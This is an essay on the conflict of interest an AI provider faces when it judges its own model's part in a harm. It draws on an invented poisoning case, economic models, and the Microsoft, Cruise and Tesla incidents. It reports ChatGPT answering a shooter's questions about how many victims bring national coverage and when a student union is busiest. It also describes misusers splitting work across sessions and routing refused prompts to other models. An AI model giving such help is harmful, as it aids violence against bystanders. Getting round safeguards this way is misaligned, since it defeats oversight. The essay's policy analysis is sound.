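# When an AI provider judges its own model's part in a harm

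## What does a provider judge after a harm, and why is that a conflict of interest?

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, sell access to AI models hosted on servers rather than on customers' own computers, so every request passes through the company's systems. When someone uses one of these models to prepare a fraud, a break-in or a killing, the company (hereafter "the provider") usually holds the only full record of what that person asked and how the model responded. It is also often the first to tell the public how much the model contributed.

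OpenAI and Anthropic both publish regular accounts of the misuse they find. OpenAI began in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by the time it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026 and range from dating scams to biology. These accounts describe what strangers did and, unavoidably, how the company's own product behaved.

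"Attribution" here means a finding about what part a model played in a harm. In security work, it means identifying the attacker, and Anthropic uses it that way when it ties a hacking group to Russian espionage. "Uplift" is how much more likely, faster or worse the harm became because the person had the model rather than the next best source of help.

### An invented case

Suppose four people in the same office fall ill, one of them dies, and a laboratory finds a toxin. The police arrest a colleague and find five weeks of chatbot conversations on his phone, the last from the day before the poisoning. Some are about poisons, some are about his grievances at work, and many are about nothing in particular. The model refused several of his requests and answered others. In the third week, an automated filter flagged one conversation, and an employee of the provider read it, judged the risk low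 and closed the matter. A week after the arrest, the provider announces that it has reviewed the account, that it is helping the police, and that its model added nothing to what the man could have found himself.

The announcement may well be true, but it combines answers to three questions that need very different evidence: whether the man used the model, whether the model's help mattered, and whether the company acted properly on what it knew.

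Whether someone used the model is mostly a matter of record, because the provider can look up the account, the times, the prompts and the outputs. But several people may be using one account. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to an account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. Users can also be wrong about which model they are using. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed them Claude's replies, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model. These are still problems of finding and matching records, and two competent people with the same complete records should reach the same answer.

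Whether the help mattered depends on what would have happened without the model, which logs don't record. A provider can also choose how to measure the difference. Anthropic compares the speed, scale and depth of the harm with AI to those of the harm without it. In the cyber cases of its October 2025 report, OpenAI asked whether the model had given the attackers any new capability beyond what public sources offered. It concluded that the model had not done so for one group of Chinese-language accounts, whose operators had mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". By Anthropic's measure, efficiency is a form of uplift. If a model helped a poisoner finish in five weeks instead of a year but taught him nothing new, that would be a large uplift by Anthropic's measure and no new capability by OpenAI's.

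Such a finding involves a lot of judgement. For example, in May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about avian influenza and its adaptation to mammals. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases meant harm. It examined the exchanges and estimated that the uplift was limited, "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". Classing help with study design as clerical is itself a judgement, and another biologist might disagree. Anthropic also notes that the researcher had access only to two of its weaker models, which cannot do expert-level biology. That is a reasonable ground for the estimate, but it is evidence about the models in general more than about what this researcher accomplished with them.

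To answer the conduct question, the company has to judge its own actions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It keeps the criteria flexible because a user may never state the target, the means and the timing. If the invented provider has a similar rule, the employee who closed the matter in week three may have applied it correctly, or she may have read one conversation when the danger was visible only across several. The rule itself may also have been too narrow. Whether a company "knew" about something its filter flagged but nobody read is also open to interpretation.

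### How a threat-intelligence team works

These answers usually come from a threat-intelligence team, the provider's staff who look for and investigate misuse. Their work begins with detection, which is mostly automatic. OpenAI runs classifiers (programs that sort content by risk), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match known material, and trained reviewers assess whatever these flag. Investigators also look for misuse on their own. Anthropic used both automated safeguards and its team's investigations to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and its staff produced a summary for each one.

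Next, the provider judges which accounts are linked. For OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators looked at the language of the prompts and the use of VPNs, which hide a user's location, and then at how accounts on the social network X reposted one another or quoted the same post within a few hours. In an earlier case, the link was a single email address, which someone had used both to register a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages. OpenAI also noted that the content in its 2026 case overlapped with that of an older operation, but said this was not enough to establish a connection. In the poisoning case, if a second account showed that the model had answered reworded versions of the questions it refused in the first, those refusals would count for rather little.

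Someone then has to read and interpret the logs. Much of the activity falls into what OpenAI calls a gray zone, where the same request could come from a student or a criminal, so its investigators look at patterns of behaviour over time. Anthropic's team encountered weapons developers who had split their work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. An investigator who reads five weeks of chats knowing that a woman has died will see things that the reviewer in week three could not have seen, and that affects what the investigator can fairly say about the reviewer.

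If the investigators find a violation, the provider bans the accounts. In its weapons cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor. A ban does not always keep someone out. The operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude was back within days. Some bans are also mistaken. For July to December 2025, Anthropic counted 52,000 appeals from banned users and upheld about 1,700, or roughly 3 per cent. Those figures cover all kinds of bans, and they don't show how many of the rejected appeals should have succeeded, because Anthropic decided the appeals too.

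Providers investigate cases that look like serious real-world harm more deeply, and refer some of them to the police. They also warn one another and sometimes the victims, and they publish reports on a few cases. OpenAI's case studies of October 2025 cover the actor, the actor's behaviour, what the model produced and the impact, in that order. The finding on whether the model's help mattered appears in the last part, often in a sentence or two. Readers get the conclusion and some examples but not the logs. In its biology cases, Anthropic also withholds the institutions, countries, biological agents and techniques. It has good reasons, including the safety of scientists who may have done nothing wrong. But without the logs and these details, outsiders cannot check a finding that the model's help was "limited".

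### Which records only the provider holds

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to find the causes of an incident involving an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser. The list includes activity logs containing the prompts, any outside material that went into the model, its reasoning traces (the text it generates while working towards an answer), its outputs and actions, and the timestamps and identifiers that link them. The investigator would also need the exact model version and settings, the history of changes to the system, and details of the tools.

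The police in the invented case have the suspect's phone, so they can probably read the visible conversation. But the phone doesn't contain the filter's decisions, the note the reviewer left in week three, or the links to other accounts. It may not contain the reasoning trace either. With Claude, for example, Anthropic keeps the raw reasoning and returns only a reference to it.

The provider's record can be incomplete. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Five weeks is longer than 30 days, so on the default schedule the earliest chats would have begun to disappear before the victims fell ill, unless the provider had already marked them as a violation.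 In this case, the reviewer had closed the matter. The evidence left for judging the provider's conduct would then depend partly on its own earlier decision about the chats.

The provider also never had some of the evidence about the harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes threat actors who use different AI models at different points in their work. When Claude would refuse a prompt, the platform for virologists sent it to a competitor's model. OpenAI said it could not verify anything a Russian-speaking malware developer did off its platform, but it also reported finding no evidence that ChatGPT had given him anything he couldn't have got from public sources. That is a weaker claim than saying ChatGPT added nothing, because the search covered only one company's logs.

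### What a conflict of interest is

The definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers take money from companies whose products they assess. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) describes it as a set of conditions under which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is what the judgement is supposed to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain, typically money.

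A US Institute of Medicine committee built on Thompson's work in its 2009 report, in the chapter published by the National Academies as *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The committee defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. Replacing Thompson's "tends to" with "risk" makes it clear that a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. The committee also says that secondary interests are mostly legitimate, within limits, and include recognition and advancement as well as money. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts more.

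People tend to take offence when told they have a conflict of interest. The committee replies that the finding is a judgement about the situation, not about the professional in it. Outsiders can seldom establish motives, and seriously trying to would be intrusive and slow. Asking to be judged on the decision rather than the interests doesn't help much either, because many of those who depend on the decision can't assess it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage. Many decisions, including the uplift finding in the poisoning, are also close calls with plausible reasons on either side.

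For the provider, the primary interest is an accurate account of the model's part in the death, which the families, the police and the public all need. The secondary interests are the company's revenue, reputation and legal exposure. The definition applies to a provider because asking others to rely on its findings gives it a duty to report them accurately, much as a doctor has accepted a duty to patients. Anthropic writes that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse, and both companies offer their findings to governments and the public as information to act on. If providers kept quiet or spoke only through their lawyers, one could fairly object that the definition doesn't transfer, since a company is openly there to earn money and nobody expects a neutral verdict from it.

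The committee distinguishes conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties collide, as when a doctor must choose between a patient's confidentiality and the safety of someone the patient might infect. The employee in week three faced a similar choice between a user's privacy and the safety of people he might hurt. She could have chosen wrongly even if no secondary interest influenced her. The conflict of interest arises later, when her employer decides whether to call her choice a mistake.

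### The case for letting the provider judge

The present arrangement has considerable advantages, one of which is that providers act quickly. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Anthropic's team spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying targets as it worked. Providers also see evidence that nobody else does. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally reconstructed weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas Anthropic could observe a cell in Yemen returning to Claude within hours of a rocket test to work out why the test had apparently failed.

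Privacy is another reason for the provider to review the logs itself. Logs contain private conversations of people who are not suspected of anything, including everyone who happened to share a reseller's account, and OpenAI limits what even its own reviewers can see. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators with access to confidential incident data may lack the technical skill to analyse it in depth. They also note that the companies' internal analysis is mostly unpublished, follows no common standard and has no outside check.

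These arguments are strongest when something must happen quickly, such as closing an account or warning a target. They are much weaker once the victim is dead and the suspect is in custody, when a few more weeks would do little harm. Sole access is a reason for the provider to take part in the inquiry, but it also makes an error in the provider's finding very hard for anyone else to catch. The provider is an expert on its model, but judging what the model added to this poisoning would also require a toxicologist and the police's knowledge of what else the man had read, whom he had asked and what he could already do.

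## Which way do the incentives push, and do such incentives change what investigators report?

A week after the arrest in the invented poisoning, the provider announced that its model had added nothing. Regulators, investors, customers, the police, rival AI companies and the family's lawyers will all read that announcement. Each can help or hurt the provider, and what the provider wants them to believe depends mostly on whether it missed the harm or caught it.

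### A harm the provider missed

In the poisoning, the provider missed the harm. If the family sues, they will have to persuade a court that the model contributed to the death, and an admission by the provider would greatly help their case. Damages can be large. In August 2025, a Miami jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and a federal judge has since refused to overturn it (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) describes growing legal risks from cyber incidents linked to the company's models, after it alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity. Such warnings help the recipients protect themselves, but possible plaintiffs also learn from them that they may have a claim.

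A regulator would probably care more about the employee who closed the matter in week three. If the model gave the man nothing useful, her decision did little damage. A finding of low uplift therefore also protects the company on the question of her conduct, even though the two questions need different evidence.

For investors, a model that helped to kill someone means lawsuits, stricter safeguards and perhaps delayed products. Business customers may wonder what their own staff could do with it, and rivals' salespeople would have reason to encourage that worry. The provider can ease these concerns by saying that any other model, or a search engine, would have given the same answers. It has less reason to play down the model's part with the police, because a full account of the conversations makes the provider a valuable witness, though detectives may also ask why nobody called them in week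 three.

### A harm the provider caught

If the employee had read all the conversations in week three, banned the man and called the police, and nobody had fallen ill, the provider would gain from describing a capable man with a workable plan, because stopping a more serious threat is more impressive. Customers and investors would learn that the model is powerful and under the company's control, and regulators would learn that voluntary safeguards work. No grieving family would sue, so the provider would no longer have its main reason to play down the model's answers.

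A provider could describe the same answers about toxins as "freely available information" after a death and as "dangerous assistance" after it helped prevent one. It could defend either description without lying, because how much the model helped depends largely on what the man would have managed alone. It could also combine the two by saying that the threat was grave, the model helped only slightly, and the provider's own intervention was decisive.

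### What pushes towards accuracy

Some incentives push toward accurate reporting, because lying to a regulator can be a crime. In 2024, the self-driving car company Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine over a false record it had given to a federal agency (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Such penalties work best on statements of fact that a prosecutor can prove false, such as "The man did not use our model." It would be hard to convict anyone for saying "Our model's help was limited", because that is mostly a judgement.

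People who take jobs in threat intelligence generally want to find misuse, and they have professional reputations outside the company. They can also leave and say why. Ruberry reports that an OpenAI employee announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* in October 2026, writing that he had "decided that the current path is unacceptable". But the people who know the facts of a case may not write the public statement, and their objections may never be heard outside the company.

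Being caught in a misleading statement can cost a company much more than admitting the truth at the start would have. How much this deters the company depends on how likely it is to be caught. If a misleading statement saves $10 million and exposure would cost $100 million, the company still gains financially, on average, when the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent. A company that holds the only complete logs can reasonably expect that chance to be low, at least until a court orders it to produce them or an employee talks.

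Finally, a company that campaigns for AI regulation has an interest in showing that the risks are real, so it may be readier than others to publish findings of high uplift. I don't expect this to cancel the incentive to deny its model's part in a harm. The company can tell legislators that AI will soon be dangerous and tell a court that its model contributed nothing to a particular death, and both statements may be true. Where the interest in showing risk is stronger, it can lead the company to overstate its model's part.

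### What an unverified denial is worth

Suppose that, before the provider has said anything, a well-informed outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the model materially helped the poisoner. She thinks a provider would deny this in 95 per cent of cases where its model hadn't helped and in 80 per cent of cases where it had. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to calculate how much the denial should change her mind.

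In 1,000 such cases, the model helped in 300, and the provider denies it in 240 of those. The model didn't help in the other 700, and the provider denies it in 665 of those. Of the 905 denials, 240 are wrong, so a denial lowers her estimate of the chance that the model helped from 30 per cent to about 27.

Now suppose an outside reviewer would deny material help in 90 per cent of the cases where the model gave none and in 10 per cent of the cases where it gave some. The reviewer would issue 630 correct denials and 30 wrong ones, so after a denial the chance that the model helped falls to about 5 per cent.

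The general rule, which is Bayes' theorem written in odds, is:

odds after the denial = odds before × (chance of a denial if the model helped ÷ chance of a denial if it didn't)

The ratio in brackets is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, for the provider and 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.11, for the reviewer. When the ratio is close to 1, the outsider learns almost nothing from the denial, even if everyone who worked on it was sincere. The 80 per cent can include honest mistakes, such as those made by an investigator who saw only one of the accounts the man was using.

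The reviewer in this example wrongly blames the model more often than the provider does, in 70 rather than 35 of the 700 cases where the model didn't help. An admission by the provider would also be quite strong evidence. The provider makes 95 admissions in the 1,000 cases and 60 of them are right, so an admission would raise the chance that the model helped from 30 to about 63 per cent. It makes sense to give more weight to what a company says against its own interest.

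The result depends heavily on the 80 per cent figure, and nobody knows the real figure for any provider. If it were 40 per cent, a denial would lower the chance to about 15 per cent, which would make the denial useful evidence. Someone who trusts providers more than the outsider does should dispute the 80 per cent rather than the arithmetic.

### Three economic models of disclosure

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analysed "cheap talk", in which an interested party can say anything, without penalty and without being checked, to someone who has to act on what that party knows. The two sides want somewhat different actions. The paper showed that some information can still get through, but only in coarse categories, which get coarser as the interests diverge.

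To apply their standard example here, put uplift on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The public wants its estimate to match the truth, and the provider wants the estimate to be 0.1 too low. Each side's loss grows with the square of the estimate's distance from what it wants. If the public believed exact figures, the provider would subtract 0.1 from every one, so the public can't trust exact figures. The most informative stable arrangement has two messages, "limited" for anything below 0.7 and "substantial" for anything above. The public's best estimate is 0.35 after hearing "limited" and 0.85 after hearing "substantial", the midpoints of the two ranges. A provider whose model gave uplift of exactly 0.7 would want the public to believe 0.6, which is equally far from both estimates, so it would have no reason to prefer either message. If the provider wanted the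 estimate to be at least 0.25 too low, no message would convey any information about uplift.

This describes a one-adjective uplift finding fairly well. But the model assumes that lying has no consequences for the liar, and it did for Cruise. The model also assumes that the provider knows the true uplift and that the public knows how biased the provider is. In the poisoning case, the provider may not know what the man could have done alone, and outsiders can only guess how much the provider's interests influence its investigators.

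The outlook is much better if the informed side can prove what it says. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom considered a seller who can stay silent about a product but cannot lie about it, because buyers can verify whatever the seller shows them. Sensible buyers then treat silence as a bad sign, so the seller with the best product discloses. Silence now looks worse for the seller with the next best product, who discloses too, and so on until almost everyone has. On this reasoning, a provider whose logs would show that its model was not at fault should be eager to have them verified, and the public should be suspicious of a provider that refuses.

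However, this only works if the public knows that the provider has the evidence and could easily show it. The provider may have deleted the early chats under a 30-day retention rule. The logs also contain private conversations and, after a biological attack, might include information that nobody should publish. A provider with embarrassing logs can therefore give the same reasons for silence as a provider with harmless ones. Confidential review removes part of this excuse, since a reviewer can examine dangerous or private material without publishing it.

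Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked how an enforcer could get offenders to turn themselves in. Suppose the fine for a violation is $10 million and the enforcer detects one violation in ten, so the expected fine is $1 million. If the enforcer reduces the fine to slightly less than $1 million for anyone who self-reports, a company that cares only about the average cost will report. The threat of punishment deters about as much as before, and the enforcer saves the cost of many investigations.

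This seems harder to apply to uplift. Kaplow and Shavell assume a defined violation that the offender knows it has committed, whereas "our model helped somewhat" is usually neither a defined offence nor a known fact. The discount also has to match the chance of detection. If only the company has the logs and that chance is 1 per cent, the reduced fine must be below $100,000, which might look absurd after a death. A regulator's discount also doesn't settle the family's claim, and the company's report might strengthen that claim. The idea fits the conduct question better, because a law could define failing to refer an imminent threat to the police as a violation, and the provider would often know that this had happened.

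### What the sponsorship and bargaining studies found

These models assume that people calculate. The evidence from medicine is more direct, because many researchers have compared studies that companies paid for with studies that they didn't. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, or systematic summary of medical evidence, covers 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Each paper compared many studies by who had sponsored them.

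Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were more likely to find that its product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also had more favourable conclusions, and those conclusions agreed with the results less often (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Only six papers looked at this agreement, but it is closely relevant to misuse reports, where readers see the conclusion and only a selection of the results.

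Lundh and colleagues also concluded that the flaws standard checks look for couldn't explain the difference. A company can run a technically sound trial and still get a favorable result, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. An AI provider can make a similar choice when it assesses uplift, because its model's contribution will look smaller compared with what an expert could do with a good library than with what a novice could do with a search engine.

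The review doesn't prove that sponsorship caused all of the difference, because companies may fund products that are more likely to work. A field experiment in India that changed who paid pollution auditors gives better evidence about cause. The review also concerns efficacy, while a provider judging its model after a death is closer to a manufacturer judging whether its drug killed a patient. I still expect a similar or larger effect, because drug trials usually have protocols written in advance and regulators who can ask for data, and uplift findings have neither.

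People who make such judgements may not notice that incentives are influencing them. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the case documents from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before bargaining, each student guessed how much a real judge had awarded based on the same documents, and earned a bonus for a good guess. The pair then tried to settle, and delay cost both of them money.

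The experimenters told some students which side they were on before they read the papers and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their side in advance, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Students who already knew their side also disagreed more about what the judge had awarded, despite the bonus for accuracy. As they read, they seem to have given more weight to whatever helped their own side. In later work, the same group found that asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining made agreement much more likely.

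The effect may not carry over to a threat-intelligence team, whose members are professional investigators rather than students with a few dollars at stake, and who aren't arguing one side of a lawsuit. But an employee who opens the poisoner's logs already knows that her employer made the model. If the effect does carry over, telling her to be honest won't do much, because she already believes she is. It might help more to have her write down the best case that the model made a difference before she reaches a conclusion.

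### Microsoft, Cruise and Tesla

No one has made anything like the Cochrane comparison for providers' uplift findings. The closest evidence comes from cases in which other technology companies held most of the records of an incident, gave an account of it and later had to change that account.

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and private experts, found that the hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user's identity. According to the review, Microsoft told customers on 6 September 2023 that it had concluded its investigation. Microsoft said the key had most probably been stolen from a "crash dump", a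 snapshot of a crashed process, which was produced by a system crash in 2021 and wrongly contained the key. Microsoft had then moved the dump to a network that the hackers could reach.

Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It realised soon after publication that the post was wrong, and told the Board so in November, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft knew how the thieves had got in could not properly judge whether the thieves might get in again. When the Board asked about plans for a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice.

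Microsoft found this mistake itself, and the Board credits it with full cooperation, so I read the case as evidence about correction more than about the original finding. An honest investigator can settle on a wrong explanation, particularly a reassuring one. The outsiders added pressure to disclose the mistake publicly. They also had trouble checking other parts of Microsoft's account. Microsoft first told the US Department of Commerce that the hackers had taken the department's data on 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed access from 6 June. The department couldn't complete its own assessment because Microsoft had given it only part of the data.

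The Cruise case is closer to the poisoning, because the company first tried to establish that somebody else was to blame. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The car then began to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Early news stories blamed Cruise for the whole accident. Cruise had a video showing that another car had hit her first, and its executives spent much of the night trying to correct the stories.

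The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed that night in a report for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and Cruise filed the report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). At 3:45 a.m., an engineer posted in an internal channel that the car had driven on after the collision, and he confirmed to a colleague that he believed the woman had been under it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met government officials that day. In most of those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play the full video without pointing out the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it.

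According to Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise sent the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, at 1:40 that afternoon. Less than an hour later, it filed a written report that left out the dragging. A paralegal filed the next report eight days later and also left out the dragging, because nobody had told the paralegal to add it. The regulator therefore had both the evidence and a misleading account of it. An AI company could similarly hand over complete logs with a summary that covers only the refusals.

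Even a large and critical inquiry can stop short of the most damaging conclusion when its client is the company under investigation. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. It severely criticised Cruise's leaders, but said the evidence so far did not establish that they or other employees had intended to mislead regulators. About ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, because Quinn Emanuel was still reviewing documents and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it didn't interview any of the regulators who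 said Cruise had misled them.

In the third case, the parties disputed whether the evidence existed. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was looking for his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. The car had saved what its cameras detected to a file called a collision snapshot. The plaintiffs asked for this file for years, and Tesla said it didn't have it.

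In 2024, the plaintiffs recovered the car's Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had experience with damaged Teslas. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that he needed only minutes with a copy of the computer's contents to find the data and confirmation that Tesla's servers had received it moments after the crash. Electrek (2025), in an article highly critical of Tesla, reports that Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, also concluded from the computer's records that Tesla had received the data. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

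Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" but hadn't hidden anything. He argued that the snapshot helped Tesla, because it showed the driver would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The judge didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it. Tesla had said the driver was fully to blame, but the jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable. Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief asking the court to throw out the verdict.

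The plaintiffs could correct Tesla because the police had kept the car's computer for five years. With a hosted AI model, there is usually no such object. If the provider said it could no longer find the filter's decisions or the reviewer's note, the family would have no computer from which a hacker could recover them.

These three cases are well known because the companies' accounts failed, so they aren't evidence that company accounts are usually wrong. They also don't show that incentives caused the errors, since Microsoft may have been mistaken and Tesla may have been clumsy. It is unsurprising that the errors mostly favored the companies, because plaintiffs and regulators look for such errors, while companies have good reason to correct errors that hurt them.

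The selection could also make companies look better than they are, because misleading accounts that nobody exposed are missing too. Luu thinks Cruise was probably more transparent than most major technology companies would be. Outsiders would need to re-examine a random sample of providers' findings, including undisputed ones, to replace the invented 95 and 80 per cent with real figures.

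## Does it matter that the information was publicly available?

OpenAI has responded to at least two attacks by saying that ChatGPT gave the attacker only information that was already public. That doesn't rule out uplift, which depends on what each attacker would have managed without the model.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student there, faces two charges of murder and seven of attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. The local prosecutor's office gave his ChatGPT messages to a news site, the Florida Phoenix, so outsiders can compare OpenAI's account of the conversations with the conversations themselves, which is rare.

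WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026), a reprint of a Florida Phoenix article, reports a total of more than 13,000 messages since March 2024. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), whose reporter read all of Ikner's prompts, counts more than 6,600 from him in the year before the shooting. The two figures are consistent if the larger one includes ChatGPT's replies.

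Much of this was ordinary. Ikner asked about homework, haircuts, his weight and how to talk to girls. He also asked at least three times about the man who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. He said repeatedly that he wanted to die, and ChatGPT responded with sympathy and suggested crisis lines. A month before the shooting, Ikner asked whether he would survive crashing a Hummer into a petrol pump and whether this would count as terrorism.

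On the morning of the attack, he asked ChatGPT eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings in just under three hours, by Mother Jones' count. At 9:27 he asked how many victims a shooting needed to get into the media. ChatGPT said the unofficial threshold for national coverage was three deaths. He then asked about three or more victims at FSU, and ChatGPT replied that this would almost certainly make the national news. Deseret News' *Is ChatGPT complicit in murder?* (2026) reproduces a longer version of the first answer from a lawsuit. In that version, ChatGPT added that fewer victims could be enough if children were among them.

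He uploaded pictures of his pistol and ammunition, and ChatGPT commented on both. He asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT answered that it was around weekday lunchtimes, from 11:30 to 1:30. His last question, a few minutes before noon, was about the safety catch on his shotgun. The shooting began about three minutes later. According to Mother Jones, the shotgun failed and he used the pistol.

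OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual responses "with information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Both claims are about what ChatGPT contributed. OpenAI has said of its own conduct that it found the account after learning of the shooting in late April 2025 and passed the information to the police. It hasn't said whether its automated filters had flagged the account before then.

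### The Florida investigations and lawsuits

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He relies on a Florida law that treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal, meaning they are as guilty as the person who commits it. He said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges. His office has subpoenaed internal policies and training materials, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*.

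Under a law of this kind, it makes little difference that the information was public. A man who tells a burglar when a shop closes may be an accomplice even if the hours are posted on the door. His guilt usually depends on whether he knew about the burglary and meant to help, and it is hard to say what it would mean for ChatGPT to know or intend something. Uthmeier may also see a gap in the law. WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that he will push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes.

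The state has also brought a civil suit. Its complaint of 1 June 2026 accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters and of marketing ChatGPT as safe without adequate warnings (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Uthmeier made a further filing in the case in September to prevent development at OpenAI.

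Victims and their families are suing separately in federal court. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued in May 2026. She argues that the conversations, taken together, would have led any thinking person to conclude that Ikner was about to hurt people. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss these suits. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports that in September the company argued it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn. By October, OpenAI had turned its press statement about public facts into a legal defence. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports its arguments that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and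 that ChatGPT isn't a product at all, let alone a defective one. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, doesn't shield OpenAI (*Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, Law360).

On 25 November 2026, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI wanted the court to dismiss the plaintiffs' amended complaints too. The parties were still arguing about whether the cases could go ahead, and no jury had considered how much ChatGPT contributed.

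Ikner's trial begins on 8 June 2027. His lawyers have asked the state for everything it has gathered on OpenAI, including anything that might help his case on guilt or the penalty, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. They may hope to show that ChatGPT influenced him, which might help him avoid a death sentence. The defence, like OpenAI, therefore has an interest in how large ChatGPT's part looks.

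### Las Vegas, and the absence of a biological case

In January 2025, a US soldier named Matthew Livelsberger shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Police said he had asked ChatGPT beforehand about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Fortune, 2025).

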